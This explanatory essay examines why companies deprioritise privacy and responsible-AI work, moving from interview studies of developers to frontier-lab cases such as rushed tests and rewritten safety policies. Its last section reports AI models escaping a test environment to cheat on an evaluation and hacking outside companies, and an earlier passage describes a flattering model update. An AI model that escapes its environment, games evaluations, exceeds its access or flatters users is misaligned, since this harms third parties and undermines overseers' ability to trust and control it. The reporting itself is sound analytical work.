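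In some teams, an employee who cares strongly about privacy unofficially takes responsibility for it and promotes it among colleagues, often in informal conversations or code reviews. Researchers call these employees "privacy champions". Tahaei and colleagues interviewed 12 of them and recommend that companies support them, but also conclude that when nobody has dedicated time for privacy, it becomes a low priority or is left until after the design. Champions may also leave companies that treat privacy badly, where they are most needed.

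### Who bears the loss?

Even a team with a clear, checkable task and someone to do it may have good reasons to build a feature instead. Personal data is often worth money to the company that holds it. When Hadar and colleagues asked whether an app should collect personal information by default, one participant said of course it should, because "We make a living by it". Another said that the company should delete business data once it became obsolete, after four or five years, but never did. If those records leak, the customers suffer most of the harm, although they gained nothing from the company keeping the data.

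The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom gave a general explanation for this kind of neglect in a 1991 paper about employees with several tasks. If an employer pays for the results it can measure well, employees will move their time away from tasks that are harder to measure, even when these matter more. For example, teachers whose pay depends on test scores have a reason to spend more time on what the tests cover and less on creative thinking. The employer may do better to weaken the reward for the measurable task or give the other task to separate staff. The argument applies directly to software teams, because finished features are easy to count and privacy is hard to measure.

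Suppose a team has one day to spend on either a feature or privacy. The feature would earn the team 1 point, in the form of praise, a bonus or a better chance of promotion. The privacy work would prevent an expected loss of 3 points, for instance by removing a 1% chance of a leak that would do 300 points of damage. But the team bears only 10% of any loss, since most of the damage falls on users and some on the rest of the company. The team therefore compares 1 point for the feature with 0.3 for privacy and builds the feature, although the privacy work is worth three times as much overall.

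The team would choose privacy once it bore more than a third of the 3-point loss, because its share would then exceed the 1 point it earns for the feature day. Managers could also get the team to choose privacy by cutting that reward to 0.2 points, even if the team still bore only 10% of the loss, or 0.3 points. This is the weaker reward that Holmström and Milgrom had in mind.

Vague requirements and missing checks make the problem worse. Suppose half of all privacy days achieve nothing, because the team misunderstood the requirement or nobody noticed that the work had failed. A privacy day prevents an expected loss of only 1.5 points, and the team will choose the feature unless it bears more than two thirds of the loss. If three quarters of privacy days achieve nothing, the figure drops to 0.75 points, and the feature is the better choice even when we count the harm to users. Some neglect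 of privacy could therefore be a sensible response to requirements that nobody knows how to meet, in which case stronger penalties alone would be the wrong remedy.

The example leaves out any concern that developers have for users. Tahaei and colleagues asked 400 people with experience of developing mobile apps to choose between personalised adverts and adverts that use less personal data. Participants were less likely to choose the personalised adverts if they had been told what the choice meant for users' privacy. This information did not change what participants stood to gain or lose, so some of them evidently cared about users, or at least about appearing to. But at work, unlike in a survey, choosing the private option can reduce revenue or take more time.

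### Privacy as a hygiene factor

In the example, all of the team's 0.3 points come from avoiding blame. The psychologist Frederick Herzberg called pay and working conditions "hygiene factors" because employees are unhappy when these are bad but not especially motivated when they are good. Privacy may play a similar role in a product. It attracts little praise when everything is in order and a great deal of blame when something goes wrong.

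If privacy is a hygiene factor, we would expect companies to do just enough to stay out of trouble, and many of the accounts fit this. Eight of the ten privacy experts interviewed by Horstmann and colleagues named fear of fines as a main reason to implement privacy requirements correctly. A designer in another study saw a debate about a cookie banner reach management, which decided to do only the minimum. A participant told Hadar and colleagues that their company had given a customer's call records to his wife, who discovered from them that he was having an affair. The company introduced rules for checking callers' identities only after a lawsuit.

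A small risk also makes it hard to learn from experience. If skipping a day of privacy work carries a 1% chance of a leak, about 99 of every 100 teams that skip it will never have a leak. Their managers see an extra feature and no harm, while a team that did the work cannot show that it prevented a leak.

The comparison with hygiene has limits, because some people do expect credit for privacy. Three coordinators and one developer told Horstmann and colleagues that their customers' wishes were a reason to work on privacy. The privacy champions Tahaei and colleagues interviewed believed it could strengthen a company's brand and increase its sales. Beliefs are weaker evidence than sales figures, but a company selling to hospitals or banks may well win contracts through good privacy. The hygiene comparison fits best where customers cannot compare products on privacy or do not pay for the products.

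### The first thing to go

Deadlines make teams less likely to choose privacy. If a feature has to be ready for a launch, a day spent on it may be worth 2 points to the team instead of 1, and the team will then choose privacy work only if the team bears more than two thirds of the loss from skipping it. A day of privacy work is still worth more overall, and the team can tell itself that it will do the work after the launch, but the next launch brings a new deadline.

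The clearest accounts come from people who argued for privacy and lost. For *We Wanted to Do Better Than the Law*, Yao, Cheng and Guo (2026) interviewed 12 user interface designers who had attended to privacy in their work. They found five through articles or blog posts the designers had written about privacy, and the other seven through advertisements and personal contacts. This group cannot represent designers in general, but its members recognised the privacy problem and wanted to solve it, so when their projects neglected privacy, it was not because nobody had thought of it. They describe something close to deprioritisation in the strict sense.

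One designer said that when decision-makers look for corners to cut, "privacy might be the first thing that goes". Another expected managers to reject any request for more time because the managers were worried about getting the product to market. A consultant said clients pay for every minute and don't want to spend it on the terms and conditions. A designer at an online shop with few returning customers said the staff concentrated on better campaigns and a nicer shop because they had to keep attracting new customers.

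The designers also had little power. They could make suggestions, but managers and clients decided, and developers sometimes objected afterwards that a feature needed data the design had left out. One designer put the chance of influencing privacy in a big company at "like zero".

Nine of the 20 developers whom Alhazmi and Arachchilage interviewed said they were more concerned with functionality than with privacy. "Security and privacy laws are important, but they are not a primary need," one said. Eight said that how well they could follow the GDPR's principles depended on the organisation or client. Horstmann and colleagues interviewed ten developers, and the most common complaint, made by six, was that companies did not treat privacy as a priority.

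There is less evidence from the people who set the priorities. Zhao, Wang and Zhao (2024) interviewed four product managers for *Mapping Privacy Responsibilities in Agile Development*. The managers said that privacy was important but that feature deadlines usually came first when they planned a round of work. Four interviews are little more than an illustration, but they at least suggest that developers are not simply blaming their managers for a choice the developers made themselves.

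Privacy work takes money as well as time. In *SoK*, Boteju, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2024) reviewed 39 studies of developers' privacy practices and listed higher development costs among the obstacles to using technologies that protect personal data. In the interviews by Horstmann and colleagues, seven of the 30 participants said that companies lacked resources for privacy, such as money, tools or staff. One expert said that clients found long discussions with privacy professionals too expensive. This expense helps to explain why so many experts write the requirements and then have no further involvement. A company that pays for less of an expert's time gets vaguer requirements, which its developers are more likely to get wrong.

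### How developers learn what counts

Most developers never see a calculation of points. They learn what their company wants from what managers praise, ask about and let pass. Hadar and colleagues call this the organisational privacy climate, meaning employees' shared sense of how the company expects them to treat privacy and what it rewards. This climate can differ greatly from the written policy.

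Ten of the 27 participants Hadar and colleagues interviewed described a positive privacy climate, with clear procedures and sometimes training or a person in charge of privacy. The other 17 felt that their company expected them to follow practices that did not respect privacy, in many cases against its own policy or their own values. One participant sometimes wondered whether a reason for collecting data was legal, but added, "But once I'm told to leave it, I go along with the organization." The researchers concluded that climate almost entirely determines what developers do, regardless of their own beliefs. That is a strong claim to base on 27 interviews and no observation of behaviour.

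A later survey by some of the same researchers gives a more complicated picture. *From Regulation to Engineering* (Ayalon, Toch and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers that 156 developers in the United States gave in 2020. It used structural equation modelling, which estimates how strongly several factors go together while taking the others into account. Each link has a coefficient that measures its strength, with a value near zero meaning no link.

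The direct link between a company's privacy climate and developers' reported privacy practices was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. But developers who reported a better climate also had more favourable attitudes to privacy (0.41), and those with more favourable attitudes reported more privacy practices (0.35). Multiplying the two gives a modest indirect link of about 0.14. This evidence suggests that climate affects practices by changing developers' attitudes to privacy, whereas Hadar and colleagues had described it as overriding those attitudes.

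The near-zero result may be misleading. The strongest link in the model, 0.70, was between privacy practices and how important developers considered the GDPR. One statement used to measure this importance was that people at the developer's workplace had discussed privacy more often since the GDPR. That statement comes close to describing climate, so the GDPR measure may have absorbed some of the climate's direct effect. The survey also took place at a single point in time. Developers who care about privacy may choose employers who care about it too, which would produce the same link between climate and attitudes.

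The answers also show that general approval of privacy can be far from practice. In this survey, 79% of participants agreed that management sincerely tried to use personal data only for purposes users had approved, yet 43% said they collected as much personal data as possible in case they needed it later.

### How much power do privacy officers have?

Legal scholars disagree about whether a company can overcome these pressures from within. In *Industry Unbound* (2021), Ari Waldman argues that technology companies are organised in ways that sideline privacy. Engineers work to tight deadlines and have little contact with privacy staff, who spend much of their time producing documents to demonstrate compliance. Employees who care about privacy can therefore end up helping the company collect more data. In a passage that Yao and colleagues quote, Waldman writes that these staff start to mistake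 "mere symbols of compliance" for obeying the law.

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed leading privacy officers in the United States and four European countries and found that some had gained influence, especially in the United States and Germany. These officers had the attention of top management and had made people within the business units responsible for privacy, which let them shape products while teams were still designing them.

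Both accounts can be true, because they describe different parts of the industry. Bamberger and Mulligan chose officers with a reputation for doing the job well, and a successful officer may overestimate how far a policy reaches. Waldman looked more at engineers and lawyers further down the hierarchy, who may not see what an officer prevents in a meeting with the board.

The interviews by Horstmann and colleagues partly support each side. Nine of the ten privacy experts said they usually joined a project at the beginning, as an influential officer would. But four also recalled joining after the product was in use, and only six of the ten developers said privacy work started at the beginning.

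Prybylo and colleagues tested whether having a privacy officer is associated with better results. Employees at companies with one were more confident in their company's privacy and security measures. The researchers found no significant link between having an officer and the number of privacy breaches, or whether the team had carried out a privacy impact assessment. Having an officer may also be linked to using privacy-protecting technologies (p = 0.008), but this result did not meet the stricter threshold they had set because they were running 24 tests.

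Waldman would predict this finding of more confidence without fewer breaches, but it is weak evidence against privacy officers. Larger companies are more likely to have an officer and tend to hold more data, which gives them more opportunities for a breach. An officer may also find and report breaches that would otherwise go unnoticed.

The officer's authority probably matters more than the title. If the officer can only give advice, the team still compares 1 point with 0.3, but if the officer can hold back a feature, the team doesn't earn its point until it has dealt with privacy. A developer whom Hadar and colleagues interviewed described this difference between two companies. In the one that put more emphasis on privacy, people were leading the work on it, so developers "have no choice but to treat it".

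## Do teams that build AI products treat responsible AI work the same way?

Many companies call work on the fairness, privacy, transparency and safety of their AI products "responsible AI". The people who do this work say it is deprioritised in much the same way as privacy work. Researchers have studied both mostly through interviews and surveys of employees, so the findings are easy to compare.

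*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 empirical studies. More than 120 of them contain reports that companies often do not prioritise responsible AI work over the rest of AI development.

### What a count of papers can show

The reviewers started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They kept peer-reviewed studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2018 and August 2025. They excluded research on general software engineering, so the review's evidence is largely separate from that of the privacy studies described so far.

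The problem comes up in more than 120 of the 161 papers, or about three quarters, but the share of teams that have it can be very different. The review includes 106 papers based on interviews, with 27 participants on average. If only one team in twenty neglected responsible AI work, and each study interviewed 27 people from different teams, the chance that a study included nobody from a neglectful team would be 0.95²⁷, or about 25%. The problem would therefore still come up in about 75% of the studies. Neglect is probably much more common than one team in twenty, because people at very different companies describe it as routine, but the count alone can't establish that.

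Other features of the research limit what we can infer from it. Of the 161 papers, only two report controlled experiments, three report contextual inquiry (watching people at work and questioning them as they go), and nine include participants from Asia. The reviewers have all published papers of the kind they reviewed, which helps them understand the field but makes them less independent of it.

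More than 120 of the 161 papers in Deng and colleagues' review also reported that even people assigned to responsible AI work often lacked the expertise or training to do it well. Some practitioners, for example, ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding which ones suited their product. Since the review's first count was of similar size, at least 81 papers must report both problems. As in the health app experiment, a lack of skill and a low priority often occur together, and each can make the other worse.

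### From volunteers to official roles

In late 2019, Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations who worked on projects such as testing models for bias (*Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, 2021). Fourteen worked on these projects alone, and 11 did so in their own time, outside their official jobs. Some of these volunteers had trouble explaining the work in their performance reviews.

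Most participants said their organisations acted only when the media or the law forced them to. One way to get managers' attention was to ask what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news outlet, found out about a problem. Responsibility was also unclear, and one participant kept encountering the question "Whose job is this?" In several cases, the organisation set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in a model that was about to go into use.

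Deng and colleagues found considerable progress since then. In studies published up to 2022, many developers did not consider fairness or transparency relevant to their work, and those who tested for bias usually did so on their own initiative or after a public incident. Studies since 2023 describe specialist jobs, regular fairness tests and internal policies that require checklists and audits. More teams also use ready-made software to test for bias or explain a model's output. At some companies, good documentation of how a model performs now counts towards employees' performance targets.

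Much of this evidence compares different people at different times, so part of the apparent progress could come from differences in who took part. Vaast (2025) avoided that problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people in general had come to treat AI ethics as more important, though this is still only their perception.

Lack of awareness has become a less convincing explanation for neglect. In 2019, many teams neglected fairness because nobody had raised it. By 2025 far more people knew about it, but they still complained that it was a low priority. Participants in recent studies still report having too few staff and working within deadlines and budgets set by model developers or product teams. Deng and colleagues also found that companies in regulated fields such as finance and healthcare often made fairness testing a formal requirement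 but rarely provided the support or expert staff to carry it out. Start-ups had even more difficulty because they were struggling to survive and had no dedicated team.

### Who makes the final call?

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024) looked at whether the new roles and procedures change products. Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies in the United States. Twenty-one were full-time employees, and the others were contractors or volunteers. That proportion looks like a big improvement on 2019, but the researchers found some participants by searching LinkedIn for job titles such as "AI ethics", which favours people with official roles.

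Some of the companies required product teams to pass a responsible AI review before release, alongside their privacy and security reviews. The reviews were optional when ethics staff first offered them, but managers later made them compulsory. Reviewers could insist on essential changes before a release, but fixes that would take longer received lower priority. Ethics staff and product teams sometimes agreed to spread these fixes over several releases.

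Even with such a procedure, the product team usually made the final decision. An applied scientist at a company with well-defined ethics guidelines was brought in three months before a major launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think."

The same scientist described a dispute over a generative AI product. The ethics team wanted to block certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team thought this feature was exciting and easy to sell, so it refused to restrict it at all. After negotiation, the product team kept the feature as it was and accepted the ethics team's more cautious recommendations for other parts of the system.

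This fits the strict definition of deprioritisation, because the product team knew about the concern and overrode it. But the ethics team still achieved something, and we have only its account. We also cannot tell from the interview how likely the misuse was or whether it happened.

Two participants at different companies said their companies had already known about problems that dominated the news after a generative AI release, but had not made fixing them a priority. One of the two was again the applied scientist, so the study's most striking details depend heavily on one person, although many other participants also said they had little power over products.

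Ethics staff supported some decisions to release products with known flaws. A few participants argued that a company cannot foresee every problem and needs to learn how people use a new product. One agreed with their employer's decision to market a new technology as highly experimental, so that users would expect mistakes. Several also thought product managers should make the final decision, because those managers had to weigh ethics against cost and usefulness. A company that appears to be ignoring its ethics team may therefore have made what the team considers a reasonable compromise.

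Ethics staff had much more control over measuring problems than over fixing them. Measuring a problem rarely interferes with a product team's work, but fixing it may remove a feature or delay a launch. One company added a fairness measure to the system its engineers used to compare versions of a product, but a participant said that getting people to act on the results was a separate challenge.

### Getting through as compliance or quality

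Ethics staff still won some arguments, usually by presenting a concern as something the company already cared about. Ahlawat and colleagues identified three approaches. Ethics staff could connect the concern to a current or expected law. According to one participant, a single lawyer who said that regulation required a change could overrule any number of unhappy executives. Ethics staff could also present the concern as a product defect, or wait for a public crisis, when managers briefly gave them more power.

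The earlier example, in which a team compared 1 point for a feature with 0.3 for privacy, helps explain these approaches. If a concern could lead to a fine or scandal, the company bears more of the loss, and if it involves a defect that annoys customers, the feature itself is worth less. A concern that does neither stays at 0.3. A product manager who worked on fairness said that if a fix carried no legal risk and clearly hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today".

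Some responsible AI work is therefore easier to argue for than most privacy work. Users can see a language model's invented facts and insults, unlike most privacy failures, and business customers may refuse to buy a product that produces them. Ethics staff could argue for fixing these problems without mentioning ethics. Deng and colleagues found something similar in two of the studies they reviewed, where efforts to make models easier to explain gained support once customers showed they wanted them.

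Companies neglect responsible AI concerns that do not fit their business priorities. One participant's team worked on transparency until it shifted to legal compliance, and the participant felt it was then serving the company rather than its users. Work on problems that affected small groups was hard to justify because few users would benefit. A fix that protects the company can also do harm. If a company blocks all output that contains certain words for ethnic or sexual identities, it avoids offensive results but also removes harmless mentions of those groups.

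Ahlawat and colleagues call the result "minimum viable ethics", after the minimum viable product, the simplest version of a product that a company can release. They compare it to the symbolic compliance that Waldman described in privacy departments. The comparison is partly fair, but their own interviews include examples of products that changed because of ethics work. They did not measure how often this happened, so we can't tell from the study whether such changes were typical.

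### Scores that lead to no change

Sometimes a team tests its product but changes nothing because nobody knows how to act on the results. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), Van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners between February and May 2025 about how they evaluated products built on language models. Seventeen said they had difficulty turning evaluation results into improvements.

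One reason was that the results were ambiguous. A team building a training chatbot asked a range of people to try it, and a young Black woman found it patronising, which the developers had not noticed. They accepted the criticism but could not tell from it whether to change the chatbot's instructions, its persona or the length of its answers.

The other reason was that a clear result could have many possible causes. A typical product combines a language model with written instructions, a search system that finds relevant documents, and various settings. If the product scores 4.6 out of ten, any one or several of these could be responsible. One participant said a team might have to develop a whole separate set of tests to find the cause. In conventional software, a failed test more often points to a particular piece of code.

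Some teams had also not decided what would count as a bad result. One participant's company measured groundedness, which is how well the documents a chatbot finds support its answers. The participant asked what the company would do if the score was 0.5, and the best answer was that it would "monitor for trends". Nobody would say whether a bad enough score would lead the company to withdraw the product. The company had a measurement but no acceptance criterion (see the first section), so no score could stop a release.

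Inability and deprioritisation are hard to tell apart here. A team may be unable to find the cause of a problem, but it can still postpone the launch while it looks. One participant described how colleagues reacted when an evaluation found problems late in development: "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." The participant said nobody ever invested in fixing such problems afterwards. The team had a reason to release the product because a fix was hard to find, and after the release it was no longer under pressure to find one.

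These interviews covered more than responsible AI. Many participants were testing whether a product worked at all, for example whether it accurately summarised a conversation between doctor and patient. So teams had trouble acting on evaluations even when the results concerned the product's main function, which managers presumably cared about. A team that fails to act on a fairness or safety result might not have acted on a result about quality either.

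One participant's team made its evaluation results more useful by listing the outcomes it wanted to prevent, working out what could lead to them, and turning each hazard into a specific requirement with its own test. When a test failed, the team knew which requirement the product had not met and could intervene immediately. Most participants had no such system. Ten of the 19 said they had to campaign inside their organisations for time and money for evaluation.

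### Privacy when the product is an AI model

People who develop AI products using personal data deal with both privacy and responsible AI. For *I Don't Know If We're Doing Good*, Lee, Gao and colleagues (2024) interviewed 35 of them at 25 companies. All had taken part in privacy work on a consumer product, such as a chatbot or a clothing recommendation system, so they were probably more aware of privacy than most of their colleagues.

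Their reasons for doing or avoiding privacy work were largely familiar:

| What participants mentioned | Number out of 35 |
|---|---|
| Laws and company policies led them to do privacy work | 19 |
| Privacy could attract customers or reassure clients | 9 |
| They personally wanted to build socially responsible AI | 5 |
| Privacy added to engineering costs | 19 |
| Functions and user experience came before privacy | 9 |
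| Career incentives worked against privacy | 7 |
| Privacy could make the model perform worse | 7 |
| Another team was responsible for privacy | 5 |

(These are the numbers of people who raised each point in an open interview. The other 26 participants did not necessarily disagree that functions came first.)

All five causes of neglect found in ordinary software companies also appear in these interviews. A software engineer said the team would not consider privacy until it knew users were having a good experience. A technical lead said people who did privacy properly finished less work and got promoted more slowly than their peers. Some participants could not judge whether their privacy measures worked, partly because they did not know what other companies were doing.

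Privacy conflicts more directly with the product when the product uses AI. A messaging app can usually delete old locations and still send messages just as well, but an AI model learns from data, so removing personal details or old records can make its predictions less accurate. One product director's company deleted the data of customers who had stopped using its job-matching tool, and lost historical records that its data scientists needed. The team lost part of what made the product good, as well as the time spent writing the deletion code.

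Privacy did sometimes take priority. A researcher on a health and well-being product collected less browsing data than would have been useful for the model, because of how much people would be willing to share. Another participant's team dropped a plan to use personal data for a new purpose because users had not consented.

The law pushed teams to do privacy work, but six participants said that rigid compliance rules discouraged them from doing more. When one lead designer raised users' concerns, colleagues replied that the product already met the requirements. Other teams didn't discuss privacy again when a product was based on one the company had already reviewed, even though a new product can use the same data in a way that users never agreed to.

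Lack of knowledge was also a problem. Eighteen of the 35 participants mentioned company privacy training, which they often described as too general to help with AI products. No one mentioned certain risks specific to AI, such as attacks that reconstruct personal data from a trained model. Lee and colleagues deliberately did not prompt participants about these risks, so a few may have known about them without mentioning them.

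A later experiment suggests that some of this missing knowledge is fairly easy to supply. For *PRIVY* (2026), Lee, Yang and colleagues asked 24 AI practitioners without privacy expertise to assess the privacy risks of product ideas. One group used a written template, and the other used an interactive tool with suggestions from a language model. Thirteen privacy experts rated both groups' assessments as good, and those done with the language model as better.

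If people can produce a good assessment with a template, some of the neglect in their normal jobs probably comes from not knowing where to start. But the experiment had no group that worked without either tool, so we cannot tell how much the template helped. It also gave participants time and a clear instruction to assess privacy, which many would not have had at work. The assessments concerned product ideas, so the experiment did not test whether a team would follow recommendations that delayed a launch.

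### Which kinds of safety do these studies cover?

It is fairly clear that teams building ordinary AI products treat work on the most-studied harms much as software teams treat privacy. These harms are unfair treatment of particular groups, loss of privacy, decisions that nobody can explain, and false or offensive content. However, most of the evidence comes from people whose job is to argue for this work, and much less comes from the product managers and executives who turn them down.

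The studies contain very little about catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developers' control. Deng and colleagues did not exclude this subject from their review, since their search terms included "safety" and "red teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave). But most of the studies they found concern older, predictive kinds of AI, such as models that assess loan applicants. Deng and colleagues describe research on generative AI as substantially lacking and call for studies inside frontier labs, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind.

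The individual interview studies do not fill this gap. Van der Maden and colleagues mostly interviewed practitioners who built products on other companies' models and could change a model's instructions but not the model itself. Ahlawat and colleagues did not name the eight companies in their study. Some participants may have worked on large models, but the disputes they described were about issues such as fairness, misinformation and offensive output. The study's finding that product teams usually prevail may not apply to release decisions at frontier labs, where top management is often directly involved and a safety framework may set conditions in advance.

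## When has delivery won over safety work at frontier labs?

Academic researchers have rarely seen how frontier labs decide to release a model. The public record consists of the labs' own documents, news reports that rely on anonymous employees, and statements by staff, many of whom had just left. The documents are the firmest evidence because anyone can compare a lab's promise with what the lab did, or with a later version of the promise. Employees can say more about motives, but they usually give one side of a dispute.

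### Tests that had to fit the launch date

In July 2023, OpenAI and six other companies promised the White House that people inside and outside each company would test new models before release. That December, OpenAI published the first version of its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in which it committed to testing for risks such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, was an early trial of the new procedure.

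The Washington Post reported two months later that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the launch date in advance and that staff had to fit the framework's tests into a single week. The company invited employees to the launch party before the tests began. A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful. A member of the team responsible for the tests said the team had completed them, but that this was not the best way to do it.

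This is a case of thinning, because staff did the work in less time than they wanted. We don't know whether the shorter time mattered. OpenAI's report on the model, published in August 2024, rated the risk as medium for persuasion and low in the other three categories, and the framework allowed release at medium. The timetable is more revealing than these ratings, because testing can stop a release only if the launch can wait for the results, and the leaders had set the date before they had any.

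In April 2025, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that staff and outside groups now had days to evaluate a new model, down from months. Testers had six months to evaluate GPT-4 before its release in 2023, but some had less than a week for o3, which OpenAI was about to launch. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to an early version of o3 three weeks before release but still described its testing time as short.

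OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster, and its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This is plausible for part of the work. If a test has 2,000 questions about growing dangerous viruses, and an expert needs five minutes to put each question to the model and grade the answer, one expert would take about four working weeks. A program that uses a second model as the grader might finish in an hour, and nothing is lost if it grades as accurately as the expert. But automation helps much less in finding abilities that nobody has written questions about. A GPT-4 tester told the Financial Times that some dangerous abilities had been found only after two months.

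What OpenAI tested is better evidence of whether its testing got worse than the number of days it spent, which can't settle the question. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune its models (give them extra training) for dangerous tasks to see how much harm a determined misuser could do. According to the Financial Times, it had done so only to a limited extent, with an older and less capable model. OpenAI answered that there was no agreed recipe for such tests. Days later it revised its framework, and Fortune quoted Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointing out that the new version no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models. Faster software doesn't explain why OpenAI first met the requirement only in part and then dropped it, although the company's answer suggests that the difficulty of the tests played a part as well as its priorities.

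OpenAI has described overriding a warning from some of its expert testers when it updated GPT-4o in late April 2025. The testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the automated tests and a trial with users looked good, so the company released the update. The new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts and anger so much that OpenAI came to see it as a safety problem. It withdrew the update within days and later called the decision to release it wrong. OpenAI had no release test for flattery at the time, so the testers had no test results to support their impression.

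### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to use over four years. Safety researchers need computing power to train and run the models they study, so this was in effect their research budget.

The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors, even though the team had never come close to using 20%. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied publicly that Leike was right and the company had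 a lot more to do.

The pledge was hard to check because OpenAI never explained how it would calculate the share. Suppose the company had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. The team would then be due 20 units over four years, or 5 a year. If the company's supply doubled in the first year, those 5 units would be only 2.5% of the total, far less than the fifth most people would expect. According to Fortune, the team did not receive even that smaller amount.

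OpenAI could still have made up the difference before the four years ended, but it dropped the pledge when it dissolved the team. This is one of the clearest cases of deprioritisation in the strict sense, because OpenAI had publicly recognised the need and put a number on it, and its chief executive did not dispute the complaint.

### Reports that came after the model

Labs publish the results of their safety evaluations in reports called system cards or model cards. In the White House commitments, the companies promised such reports for all significant new models. Sixteen companies, including xAI, promised similar openness at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In 2025, three labs released major models without a report.

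| Model | Released | Safety report | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 2025 | About three weeks later | Google called the release experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 2025 | None | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | About six weeks later | An adviser said xAI had run tests for dangerous abilities |

In their explanations for Gemini and GPT-4.1, the labs based whether they owed the public a report on whether they called the model "experimental" or "frontier". These labels don't change the risks of a model that many people can use. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a technology policy nonprofit, told Fortune that labs were forming a habit of launching models well before publishing the documentation they had promised, or without publishing it.

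A late report shows that a lab delayed publication, which is less serious than delaying the tests. Google said it had tested Gemini before release. But outsiders can't tell whether a lab has tested a model and not yet written up the results, or has tested very little. By the time the report appears, people have been using the model for weeks.

Labs have since become more prompt in publishing safety reports. Google and xAI published reports on launch day for Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 in November 2025, as OpenAI and Anthropic did for their main models that year. Since January 2026, a California law has also required large developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model. At OpenAI, one employee oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier launches before he resigned in autumn 2026, so reports had become routine there. His reasons for leaving, described below, suggest that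 a lab can publish its reports on time and still test with too little care.

### Promises the labs rewrote

A lab can also lower a requirement before any model fails to meet it. In April 2025, OpenAI added to its framework that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

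Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic risks, told Fortune that the "race to the bottom is speeding up". OpenAI's wording allows it to weaken its safeguards later but does not itself weaken them. Still, every safety employee can see from it that the requirement they are working to meet depends partly on what another company does.

In the same revision, OpenAI stopped testing models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. It said it would deal with this risk through its terms of service and by monitoring how people used the models. Several experts objected, including Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, who called the change a mistake given how persuasive the models were becoming. A safety researcher at another organisation thought it reasonable, partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate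 in advance. OpenAI may have stopped the tests because it didn't know how to do them well.

Fortune also reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above "medium". The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to the risk remaining after safeguards. OpenAI could already release a model with a dangerous ability if its safeguards brought the rating down to medium.

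Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, had committed the company to pause training more powerful models whenever its safety measures could not keep up, regardless of what other labs did. The revised policy narrows this commitment. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, Anthropic now promises to delay development and release as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

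Anthropic argues in the policy that if one developer pauses while others continue without strong protections, the least careful developers will set the pace, the one that paused will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world may end up less safe. The company therefore separated what it would do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promised regular public reports on the risks of its models and a roadmap of safety goals.

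If the argument is right, the old commitment was worth less than it seemed, because Anthropic could have lost influence by keeping it without slowing anyone else. Even so, Anthropic dropped a public requirement as its models approached the abilities the requirement was meant for. The new condition is also much harder to check. Outsiders could at least try to judge whether safety measures had kept up, but only Anthropic knows whether it believes it has a significant lead. If every lab adopted the same rule, it would bind at most one of them at any time, and none in a close race.

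Anthropic kept some of its limits despite competition. Axios notes that in the same period the company refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and that the department responded by cutting its use of Claude, Anthropic's model.

### Safeguards switched off inside the labs

Most of the labs' promises are tied to a model's release, but several of the most serious incidents in 2026 involved models that nobody outside the lab could yet use. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment to cheat on an evaluation and had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic reported that Claude models had hacked three companies during its own testing.

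*'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports a September briefing at which Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said that models used inside the labs had often not gone through much safety testing and lacked safeguards. He called this "potentially a factor" in recent incidents but did not link it to a particular one. OpenAI had already said that it deliberately did not enable its safeguards during the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic had also said that its models were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions.

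A lab testing whether a model can hack a company has good reason to switch off the safeguards that make the model refuse, because otherwise the test would measure only the refusal. That isn't a reason to switch off monitoring, since a monitor can watch a model without changing what it does. A model with no refusals also needs a more secure test environment than usual.

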